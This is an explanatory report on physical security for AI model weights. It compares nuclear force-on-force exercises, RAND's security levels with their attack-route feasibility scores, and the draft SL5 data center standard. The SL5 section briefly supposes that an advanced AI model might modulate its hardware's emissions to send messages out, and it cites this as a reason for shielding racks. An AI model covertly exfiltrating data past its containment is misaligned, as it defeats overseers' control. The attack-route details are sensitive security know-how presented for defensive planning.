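An AI developer could not use this threat unchanged, because the draft SL5 standard is meant to protect against states, which have people and equipment that terrorist groups lack. Someone would have to decide which parts of a state's attack a private company should stop and which the government would handle.

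### Planning the attack

A 2005 federal law requires the NRC to conduct these exercises at each plant at least once every three years. The exercises must simulate the design basis threat as closely as practicable, and the NRC must limit conflicts of interest that could influence the result. Before September 2001, each plant had an exercise about once every eight years, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*.

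According to a background paper that the NRC staff sent to the commissioners in February 2026, inspectors spend a first week at the plant. They tour the site, study the written defense plan and play out possible attacks on a tabletop model. Advisers from US Special Operations Command, which runs the military's commando units, help them look for weak points and write the attack scenarios.

The mock attackers turn each scenario into a detailed mission, and the inspectors approve it. The plant's owner then prepares instructions for the controllers, who referee the exercise. The inspectors return after two weeks, or after three weeks starting in 2027. In the meantime, the attackers rehearse, and the owner can object that part of a scenario is unrealistic, too vague or beyond the design basis threat.

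The attackers try to disable a target set, the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. In a simplified case where either of two pumps can cool the reactor alone, the target set contains both pumps, and the guards succeed if they save at least one.

During the exercise, one shift of guards protects the plant as usual while a second shift fights the mock attackers. The participants fire blanks and simulate explosives, and laser equipment records the hits. The NRC borrows this equipment from the Department of Energy because plants' own sets vary in safety and capability.

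### Scoring and recent results

In 2025, NRC inspectors classified each exercise in one of four ways. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives these results, which include one of the fuel factories:

| Outcome | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the defense plan successfully | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of a target set, but not all of it | 1 |
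| Ineffective | The defense plan failed | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something unusual made the result unreliable | 0 |

The NRC had planned 36 exercises, two at each of 18 sites, but canceled two because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in government funding. The guards failed in 2 of the 33 exercises held, or about 6 percent. From 2018 through 2025, guards failed in eight exercises, and never in more than two in a year.

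Inspectors may call an exercise indeterminate if the guards stop the attackers with tactics that are not in the defense plan or their training. This rule is reasonable because the plant could not rely on another shift to improvise in the same way.

When a plant fails an exercise, inspectors stay at the site until temporary protections are in place and later review the permanent repairs, according to the NRC (2013). The NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, also required the plant to undergo another NRC exercise.

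The formal penalty was mild. The NRC rated every failure since 2018 "Green", the lowest of its four significance levels, even though a site fails a sabotage exercise when the mock attackers simulate enough destruction to damage the core. The NRC lets the plant keep running and makes the owner fix the problem, whereas a buyer of certificates would probably expect a site that failed its main test to lose its certificate.

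Results were much worse in the 1990s. Lyman reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of them, although the owners had strengthened their defenses before the tests. Lyman, one of the program's main critics, agrees that plants have improved significantly since then. Results from the two periods are not strictly comparable, because the NRC has changed the threat, the attackers and the scoring.

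Passing a single exercise is also limited evidence that a site is secure. A plant that would lose one in five realistic assaults would still have an 80 percent chance of passing one exercise, a 64 percent chance of passing two, and about an even chance of passing three in a row. At one exercise every three years, a weak site could go undetected for a long time.

### Notice, artificial conditions and borrowed attackers

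Critics object that plants know when the attack is coming. The NRC gives advance notice so that guards with loaded weapons don't mistake the mock attackers for real ones, and so that the plant can arrange two sets of guards. But notice also lets owners prepare, so an exercise shows how well a plant can defend itself when it is ready. It may not show much about how the plant would do on an ordinary night when some guards are out sick.

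The exercise is partly artificial, because controllers call time-outs and participants have to pretend that they have blown up a door. NRC staff accept in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that such conditions can distort the result. They also planned to stop using exercises to test some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow openings in a security boundary. Other inspections would check for those weaknesses instead. Leaving this kind of entry out of exercises would be a significant omission at a data center, whose walls need many such openings.

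The staff also planned to cap how many features of the design basis threat the mock attackers could combine, using a scoring system that the industry would model on one used by the Department of Energy. The staff said this would keep scenarios challenging but reasonable for a private security force. They acknowledged that people might think the exercises no longer tested the full threat. That concern seems justified, because a real attacker would have no reason to observe the cap.

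The longest dispute has been over who should play the attackers. Before September 2001, plants often used guards from their own sites or other plants, along with members of state police tactical teams. The NRC later required a specially trained force, but critics objected that a company supplying attackers might also guard the plants, which would give its employees a reason not to embarrass their colleagues. Today the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, manages one force, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage another.

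The NRC replies that it requires a clear separation between the mock attackers and the plants' guards, and sets standards for the attackers' fitness, tactics and shooting. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, the Special Operations advisers also make their own assessment of the attackers' performance. These safeguards make it harder for the attackers to lose on purpose, but they work only while the NRC supervises the attackers and controls the scenarios.

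### From running the exercises to watching them

The industry has wanted to run the exercises itself for almost three decades. After the poor results of the 1990s, the NRC ended its program in the summer of 1998, then restored it when staff objections reached the press. Plant owners proposed to run their own exercises while the NRC observed. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's testing team, called the proposal "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". Lyman says the NRC was about to adopt it when the September 11 attacks made that politically impossible.

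The NRC has since cut the number of exercises it leads in each three-year cycle from three to two, and added an inspection of one run by the owner. It reduced the number it leads to one from January 2026. In July 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked it to stop leading exercises at operating plants.

In February 2026, the NRC staff instead proposed running two NRC exercises in a single visit, because one might end quickly or test only one line of attack. They also proposed letting owners write the detailed scenarios, subject to NRC approval, and dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", which they believed had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over planning. Owners would still have to correct weaknesses, but a failed exercise would no longer be a violation in itself.

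The commissioners went further in April 2026. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) approved the new scoring and the owners' larger role, but kept one NRC exercise per inspection instead of two. After the current cycle, which runs through 2028, NRC inspectors will only observe an exercise that the owner conducts. The staff must explain by June 2028 how this will work.

The change matters because the NRC's main protections against conflicts of interest do not apply when owners run the exercises and inspectors only observe. According to the NRC staff, these protections are an independent attack force, standard laser equipment, and scenarios that the NRC develops. The commissioners told the staff to look for unintended consequences of giving up the attack force and equipment, but did not say what should replace them.

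Lyman doubts that the change is legal, since the 2005 law says the NRC "shall conduct" the security evaluations. The agency's lawyers did not object to the staff's February proposal, but under that proposal the NRC would still have led the exercises.

The NRC defends its new inspection program by citing experience and savings in resources. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the program will use about half the previous resources while inspectors concentrate on a plant's most important security activities. For force-on-force inspections alone, NRC staff estimated that their February proposal would cut inspectors' work from 393 hours to between 144 and 208. They also argued that plant owners would learn more if they were not arguing over a pass mark.

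That may be true for a regulator, which can keep returning to a plant, but an exercise without a formal outcome is less useful as a model for certification, because an insurer or customer needs to know whether a site passed. The staff said the NRC would have to change its annual report to Congress if the exercises had no formal outcomes, so the 2025 figures may be among the last to include a count of failures.

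The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, would remove the requirement for at least ten armed responders at each plant. Owners could rely partly on the police, or entirely if the commissioners approved. Plants would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each guard would have to join a full exercise every three years instead of every year. The NRC estimates savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of them for the industry.

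NRC chairman Ho Nieh argued in a statement (NRC, 2026) that the existing rules reflect the threats and technologies of the past. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, Lyman answers that police have other duties that could delay them, and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. An exercise could help settle whether the local police can protect a particular plant if they took part without extra preparation. The same would be true of a data center that depends on the police to respond to an alarm.

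### Chemical plants and tiers of risk

The federal government took a different approach to chemical plants, sorting them into tiers by risk and setting the strictest security requirements for the most dangerous. These tiers describe how much harm an attack could do, while a safe's grade describes how well it resists attack. AI sites might need both, with the risk tier determining which resistance grade a site must reach.

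The legal authority for the chemical rules lapsed in 2023, and anyone using them as a working model would need to check whether Congress has restored it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) draws on both the nuclear and chemical programs in designing possible oversight for AI developers.

### What guards can show and what they cannot see

An exercise can reveal mistakes that no product test would find. NRC inspectors have advised plants to change how guards move and identify targets, because guards might otherwise shoot each other. NRC staff say exercises still expose weaknesses that do not appear in the written plans, even at plants that have been through several exercises.

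An exercise also tests directly whether the barriers delay attackers long enough for the guards to respond, even if a guard loses time by running to the wrong door. But the result is a win or a loss in one scenario, not a number of minutes, so it gives little help in predicting the outcome after the owner replaces a wall or moves the guardroom. Product grades are more useful for that, so a site needs both kinds of evidence.

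Applying the method to AI would require new target sets. For sabotage, the set might be the machines and power equipment whose loss would stop a training run. For theft, any storage system that holds a complete copy of the weights would be a target set by itself.

The fuel factories are a closer comparison for the theft of model weights than the power plants, because mock attackers there also try to steal nuclear material. But a factory's accounts should show when material is missing, and no such inventory would reveal a copied file. A mock assault can't test the response to a theft if nobody raises an alarm.

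An exercise lasting a few hours also cannot show whether an employee has been copying files for a year. The NRC relies on other measures against untrustworthy staff, including criminal record checks, drug tests and supervisors' observations of behavior, and inspects those measures separately. Cybersecurity inspections are also separate, and they produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, while force-on-force inspections produced five.

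## RAND's five security levels for model weights

RAND's 2024 report defined five classes of attacker and a security level to match each one, from SL1 for amateurs to SL5 for the most capable states. Governments, companies and journalists now use the levels to describe how well an AI developer guards its model weights. Developers can claim a level without passing a test, whereas the NRC defines the attacker that a nuclear site must defeat and then tests the site with mock attacks.

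### How RAND built the levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 staff at leading AI companies, six government security specialists and two experts on insider threats. The researchers defined the attackers, listed ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could use each method, and chose protective measures for each security level.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack routes in nine categories. Seven of the routes involve unauthorized physical access. RAND included a route if it found a real case, if most experts who commented thought the route new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

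RAND calls its attacker categories operational capacities, or OCs:

| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure |
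| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies and similar groups | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and access to communications networks |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

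OC3 also includes insiders, such as senior researchers, who have much less money and skill than a syndicate but already have access to sensitive systems.

According to RAND, the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. An ordinary company would therefore be much more likely to face an OC4 operation than an OC5 one, but the weights of a leading AI model could well be among a state's few top priorities.

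These definitions fit burglars poorly. The people in OC1 to OC3 are all information security specialists or insiders, and only OC4 and OC5 explicitly include people trained in physical operations. A gang skilled with drills and cutting torches but not with computers, the kind of attacker UL's safe testers imitate, does not clearly belong in any category.

### How likely the physical attacks are to work

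The experts scored each route from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND gives these scores for the physical routes:

| Physical route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
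| Access to devices in other locations | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Defeating a device's physical protection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Break-in by armed attackers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Seizure by military force | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Quiet methods generally score higher than violent ones. For an OC4 attacker, planting a device scores 4, slipping past the access controls scores 3, and an armed break-in scores only 2. The experts also had to consider whether an attacker would be willing to try each method, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the physical defenses are strong. A state that could easily overpower two guards might hold back for fear of being caught.

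The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with SL1 protection, unless the attack route is to defeat a particular defense. They therefore don't show how well a heavily guarded site would hold up against these attacks. An attack also counts as a success if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights. For example, a planted cable that gives a spy control of one useful computer would count, even if the spy still had to defeat several other defenses.

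A one-point difference between scores doesn't mean much. Each score is a rough center of the experts' opinions, most experts commented on only a minority of the attack routes, and their views on physical attacks varied widely. The physical scores may stay accurate longer than some others, because RAND marked seven routes whose nature could change very rapidly, including social engineering and all the AI-specific attacks, and none of the seven were physical.

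RAND used the scores to help decide which measures belong at which level. A defense against an attack route generally starts at the lowest level whose attacker scores more than 1 on that route. Armed break-in scores 1 up to OC3 and 2 at OC4, so defenses against it should start at SL4. Defenses against a military takeover should start at SL5.

The researchers then adjusted the lists in discussion with the experts, so the rule does not explain every choice. For example, planting a device scores 2 even for an amateur, but routine searches for such devices start only at SL3. At SL2, the main defense is to train employees never to plug in an untrusted cable or drive.

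A score of 1 can also understate the risk from repeated attempts. Suppose an armed break-in has a 5 percent chance of success, well within the range for that score. If ten gangs tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. RAND makes the same general point, which matters most for a developer with many enemies or many sites.

### Physical measures at each level

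Each level includes everything required at the levels below it, and the table shows what RAND adds at each one. A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break in, and red-teaming is a broader exercise in which specialists imitate a particular kind of attacker.

| Level | Physical measures added | Physical tests added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Weights mainly in ordinary cloud data centers, which have guards and other protection against unauthorized entry | None |
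| SL2 | Guarded data centers that admit only authorized people; restricted and logged visits; cameras, alarms, guards and ID readers at offices | No separate physical test, but an accredited outside organization reviews and penetration-tests the system |
| SL3 | Two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every path from public areas to the machines; frequent sweeps for intruders, for example hourly; routine sweeps for unauthorized devices, for example monthly | Penetration tests of physical access and the facility |
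| SL4 | Guards and digital systems on every route, so that neither one person nor two can get in without further approval; complete entry records; no phones, laptops or USB sticks in or near the protected area | Red-teaming of the physical security around the weights |
| SL5 | Several armed guards at all times; supervised access for everyone, including authorized staff; frequent inspections, for example weekly, for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables | No further physical test |

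A developer that rents ordinary cloud computers can meet the data center requirements for SL1 and SL2 without changing the building. At SL3, the developer or a high-end security company must take over physical security from the building's owner. The developer must also keep the weights on machines that no other organization uses.

RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could meet SL4. The developer's hardware would need at least its own room, out of sight of windows and away from thin walls shared with untrusted neighbors. These precautions are meant to stop eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks. Full TEMPEST protection comes only at SL5.

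At SL5, a developer must keep weights either in sealed devices that cannot release them or on a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave that network each month by any means, including on discs that someone carries out. Each disc or other storage device may hold at most a hundredth of the full weights.

For a model the size of Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, the limit for one device would be 15.6 gigabytes, which would allow a 4.7-gigabyte DVD but not a 25-gigabyte Blu-ray disc. Even a thief who used the whole monthly allowance would need more than two and a half years to remove a complete copy. The limit depends on reliable searches at the door, since one hidden two-terabyte drive could hold the whole model.

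In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. Since then, Thiergart and colleagues have drafted facility rules for it, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design that uses proven technology to run finished models at that level.

### An attacker is defined, but no pass mark

A TL-30 label on a safe means that two people tried to break in with known tools for thirty minutes and failed. SL3 reflects the researchers' judgment that an AI site with the listed measures would probably stop ten professionals working for months, but no comparable test has confirmed this.

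RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely thwart" their attackers, but defines SL5 more weakly, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

The measures specify little about how long an intruder must be delayed. SL3 requires two locked entrances but no door grade, so both doors could be no stronger than A1 under LPS 1175, or as strong as H20. No level sets a guard response time, although SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of a SCIF, whose rules do set one. A planner could not tell from an SL3 rating whether guards would arrive before an intruder reached the machines.

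The tests at SL3 and SL4 partly close this gap. For SL3, RAND describes an outside red team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and employee credentials for imitating an insider. At SL4, the team must also have a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. Like UL's safe testers, these attackers would know the design in advance.

But the physical tests have no specified tools, duration, number of attempts or pass mark. One company could hire a consultant to try the doors for an afternoon, while another could pay a team to spend three months following cleaners and copying badges. Both could report that they had carried out a physical penetration test.

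The closest thing to a pass mark is the required number of independent security layers, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Testers try each layer separately, and the system fails the test if any layer does. A building could provide some of these layers, but an assessor would need to check that they are independent, since the same stolen badge might open two locked doors.

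A full-scale test would be feasible for the lower levels. Ten professionals with $1 million and several months could imitate an OC3 syndicate, and a leading AI company could afford to hire them. Nobody could imitate OC5 this way, because the test might cost $1 billion and would need 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge. Evidence for an SL5 site would have to come from smaller tests of its parts and from analysis of how those parts work together.

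RAND did not intend the levels to serve as a certification. It calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and considers it difficult, even controversial, to judge which real systems meet them. RAND (2024) announced them as guidelines, not requirements. RAND has since examined compliance regimes in other high-risk industries.

The 2024 report adopts security measures from certification schemes but does not require certification. SL3 includes measures from a US Defense Department program for contractors, but not the program's compliance assessment. SL4 includes the controls that the US government requires of cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data, but a developer need not obtain the authorization. SL5 requires protection equivalent to that for the most restricted intelligence, but not government accreditation. This makes the levels easier to adopt,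 but it also means that no outside official checks whether a developer has implemented the measures.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and their disagreements about SL3 were mostly over details. Some thought SL3 slightly too strict and others slightly too lax.

They disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, which would make the armed guards and isolated networks of SL5 largely a waste of money. Others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case an SL5 certificate would be misleading whatever the inspector found.

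Public evidence may never settle this, because the most capable attackers work in secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The most controversial measures would slow down research. Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer cut access to perhaps a few dozen people or fewer. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave systems that hold weights, which some considered very effective and others both useless and harmful to legitimate work.

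Agreeing on which measures to include was easier than agreeing on which ones contribute most to security. This makes a site hard to grade, because an assessor who finds 90 percent of the measures in place cannot tell whether the missing 10 percent are trivial or whether the others depend on them.

### One weak category is enough

In effect, a developer's RAND security level is the lowest it reaches in any category of attack. More protection against malicious software, for example, does not make up for a gap in protection against physical intruders or bribery.

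A developer with weak controls on its staff therefore cannot raise its security level by strengthening its building. An OC3 attacker, such as a criminal group, is more likely to succeed by bribing an employee (scored 4) than by an armed break-in (scored 1).

Sella Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, gives an example in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Suppose a company lets 50 employees read the full weights and is 98 percent sure that each one won't leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them leaks the weights is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent.

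SL3 allows at most 20 people to make full copies of the weights. With the same confidence in each person, the chance that at least one is dishonest would still be about a third. The chance of a leak should be lower, because SL3 requires several people to approve each copy.

A level for weights also doesn't cover a developer's research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) defines a separate set of five levels for the methods and know-how behind AI models, and renames the original levels "weight SLs". It identifies 44 ways to steal such ideas, which can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A developer might choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its ideas.

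Protecting ideas would also require different physical security, because researchers discuss ideas wherever they work, while weights can stay in a few guarded server rooms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels for ideas to require isolated, compartmented facilities with shielding against electronic eavesdropping. They advise developers who might need such protection to plan the buildings now, because construction takes a long time.

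### The 2026 control set for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) is closer to something an assessor could use. It proposes a standardized framework of 262 controls, or individual security requirements, to protect against organized cybercrime and insider threats. RAND designed the controls so that a developer could introduce them step by step within 6 to 12 months. A developer starting from nothing would need to put about 22 to 44 controls in place each month, though leading developers should already have many of them.

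The controls come from Special Publication 800-53, a catalog that NIST maintains for US government systems. NIST selects controls from the catalog for systems of low, moderate and high impact, based on how much harm a breach could do. RAND bases its selections on the attacker instead. A developer familiar with the government's requirements would recognize the individual controls but have to apply a different selection.

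The 262 controls address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. In the 2024 scores, 29 of the 38 routes score above 1 for OC3, so applying the same cutoff to the old list does not produce the new one. RAND's summary does not identify the 31 routes or sort the controls into physical and digital ones.

The 2024 scores still suggest which physical controls SL3 needs. Three physical routes score above 1 for OC3: reaching a sensitive machine, planting a device, and getting at equipment in another location. Armed break-ins and evading access controls score 1 or lower. Unless RAND has raised those scores, an SL3 site needs to keep out a curious visitor or a dishonest contractor much more than a team with power tools, and walls with a high resistance grade would exceed what the level requires.

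An assessor could check most of the physical measures that RAND listed for SL3 in 2024:

- **Two locked entrances or checkpoints.** The assessor can compare the floor plan with the building and walk every path to the machines. The assessor should include loading docks, raised floors and maintenance passages.
- **Sweeps for intruders.** Patrol records and camera footage can show whether guards make their rounds.
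- **Sweeps for unauthorized devices.** Records show only that staff searched. To find out whether they search well, the assessor could hide a harmless device and see whether they find it.
- **Dedicated machines.** The assessor can compare an equipment list with the racks and check that no other organization uses the same computers.
- **Physical penetration tests.** A report can show who attacked the site, for how long, and whether the owner fixed the weaknesses they found.

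These checks would show that the measures exist and that staff carry them out, but not how long either entrance would resist an attack. The main physical threats at SL3 are access by deception and planted devices, so testing with the hidden device would probably be more useful than attacking the door.

### Public ratings without a certificate

People outside the companies already use the levels to grade developers' security. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo compares developers' public commitments with the levels. Google DeepMind, for example, planned SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Nevo objected that this would not protect such a model against crime syndicates or insiders. He based the comparison on the company's plans, which may since have changed, not on an inspection of its buildings.

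In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Its report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that neither is fully at SL3.

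Anthropic's statements are broadly consistent with this. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the level needed. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic called for more investment and for cooperation with government, while OpenAI said it used multiple layers of protection.

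"Just below SL3" is hard to interpret without the assessment behind it. A company might fall short because it skips the monthly search for planted devices, or because too many researchers can copy the weights. Rosen suggested isolating systems from outside networks, strengthening supply-chain controls and restricting employees' access. A customer or regulator interested in physical security would have to ask for those findings separately.

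## The SL5 standard for AI data centers

In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet protect model weights at SL5, the level at which a site might stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, began work on this in March 2025 and published version 0.1 of a standard for AI sites a year later. The draft gives builders far more detail about rooms, cables and shielding than RAND did, but it would leave each company to approve its own building.

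### The Task Force and its first draft

Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the Task Force. Data center operators, chip suppliers, government officials and the security chiefs of AI companies advise on its direction, while engineers and security specialists work out the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues count 100 people in the technical group alone. The Task Force's page on the institute's website, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives about 50 for both groups combined, perhaps because it is older. Named contributors include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), though they do not necessarily endorse the whole text.

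The Task Force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It mainly has in mind a company whose models do nearly all of its AI research. Such a company would gain more from that research than from selling access to the model, so it could more easily accept a network with no outside connections. The draft covers the weights, the company's research ideas, and the models' inputs and outputs, and it addresses both theft and sabotage.

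Thiergart and colleagues wrote the requirements as an overlay on NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalog that RAND also used for its SL3 controls. Companies that already follow the catalog can see what SL5 would add. The draft, version 0.1, has 43 controls in ten of the catalog's families, far fewer than RAND's set, because it covers only measures that take years to prepare. The complete overlay will build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information.

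Only three of the 43 controls belong to the NIST catalog's family for physical protection. They cover unescorted access, entrance vestibules and TEMPEST. Most of the building rules, including those for walls, are in a separate chapter adapted from the US government's rules for SCIFs, because the catalog has no equivalent.

### Why builders have to start early

Radio shielding works only if its conducting layer covers the walls, floor and ceiling without a break, and every door, pipe and cable that passes through it needs its own treatment. A finished data hall already has thousands of heavy racks on the floor and pipes and cables running through the walls. To add shielding, the operator would have to empty the hall or build a new shell around machines that are too expensive to leave idle. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want designers to plan the TEMPEST measures into the building from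 the start, as far as practicable.

Moving into an older secure building is unlikely to be much quicker. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026), each rack of AI accelerators draws between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. The owner of a data center designed for less power would have to rebuild it before it could run this equipment.

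Chips also take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can block the host computer from accessing their memory, encrypt the data they send one another and detect tampering. Manufacturers have to design these features in before production, so a company that wants them has to ask before the design is final. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, for example, still depend on the main processor to isolate their memory.

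The six-month target therefore assumes that the right building and chips already exist. A company could build a hall to the SL5 construction rules, run it for a few years under ordinary security, and tighten the rules on staff and networks when it needed to. One weakness of that plan is that cleaners, contractors and visitors would have had years to hide a device, so the company would need to search the hall very thoroughly before relying on it.

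### Zones inside zones

The draft divides a site into areas according to what the computers there can reach:

| Area | What it contains | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Black Zone | Systems with no network path to protected information | Completely separate network, though it may be in the same building |
| Red Zone | Every computer and terminal on the protected network | Built to SCIF-type rules; no wireless devices |
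| Weight enclave, inside a Red Zone | Systems that use the weights directly, for example to train or run the model | One site only; tested and signed code; a physical cap on outgoing data |

Red Zones can be in different cities. A company could put one in its San Francisco office to let researchers there use the protected network, but the office would then need the same construction as the data center. Those researchers still could not type commands directly into a weight enclave, since all code must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature first. Experiments that AI models write and run take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments on the protected network.

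Every Red Zone entrance has a vestibule with two interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person slipping through. Only staff at the highest of the Task Force's five vetting levels may enter without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. An outside technician who comes to replace a failed server needs a continuous escort from that level, and the company must log everything the technician does. In a large cluster where hardware fails daily, the company would need many highly vetted people just to escort repair technicians.

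The company does the vetting itself, using a disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances. It rescreens people at the highest level every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt this is enough against a foreign state, because a private employer cannot consult the records government investigators use. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts or new legislation to get adequate checks.

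### Walls, shielding and cables

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form a continuous barrier with no gaps, and must block enough sound to prevent eavesdropping. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit windows unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must not open and must have radio and optical shielding. Ducts, power lines and fire-suppression pipes must not weaken the barrier where they pass through it. Alarm sensors cover every entry point, and motion detectors cover the interior.

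The draft adopts the SCIF limits on guard response time but, like the SCIF rules, does not specify how long a wall or vestibule door must resist attack in testing.

The Red Zone's shell must keep radio signals in, and dedicated equipment on the power supply must stop anyone from reading the machines' activity from the power lines. Racks that process protected models inside a weight enclave also need their own shielded enclosures, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

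Thiergart and colleagues give two reasons for shielding the racks as well as the room. The inner layer still works if the outer one fails, and an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out. Builders have long experience of shielding rooms, but shielding a rack that draws 100 kilowatts is harder because coolant pipes and thick power cables have to enter every enclosure.

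Cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone must run in a protected distribution system, the US government's term for a hardened conduit or a cable with an alarm. The SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the SL5 draft requires it for encrypted traffic too. This is practical between neighboring buildings but much less so between cities.

For links between sites, the company must also install two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues are still unsure whether any number of such devices can secure a long-distance link against a state.

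### A cap on outgoing data

The last physical defense is a device that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave. It should work even if an attacker has taken over the computers inside and nobody has noticed, because software cannot raise the limit. Its value depends on how much larger the model is than the traffic that has to leave. If *S* is the size of the weights and *B* the cap, a thief who uses the whole link needs a time of

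T = S / B

The cap would have to be about 49 kilobytes a second for a model the size of Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) to take a year to steal.

That is a tight limit for a company whose models do its research. Suppose 1,000 copies of the model each write 50 tokens (word fragments) a second, at about four bytes per token. Together they produce 200 kilobytes a second, and a thief could send the weights out over a link that fast in 90 days. If the company sends out only a tenth of the text, it can lower the cap to 20 kilobytes a second, and the theft would take about two and a half years. Thiergart and colleagues recommend reducing output in this way. For example, the company could strip out the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or send out only a plan for an experiment and have a weaker model outside carry it out.

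The draft leaves each company to set its own cap, and a company could easily set it too high in two ways. A thief might be satisfied with a compressed copy of the model, so *S* should be the smallest size at which the model still works well. The company may also run the same model in several enclaves. A thief who controlled four could take a different quarter of the weights from each, cutting a planned year of protection to three months.

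Larger transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted drives. Unlike RAND's 2024 limit, the SL5 cap does not count data that someone carries out. The security of a large transfer therefore depends on the courier and on whoever holds the key.

The same rule makes it hard to train one model at several sites, because the chips normally exchange updates over fast links throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues mention the speculative possibility of carrying updates between sites once a day, but accept that such training may be infeasible. A company that wanted SL5 might have to fit its largest training run into one facility.

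### The company accredits itself

In the SL5 draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager takes the place of the government official who accredits a SCIF. If the site security manager takes the role, the same person could plan the building, oversee the work and approve the result.

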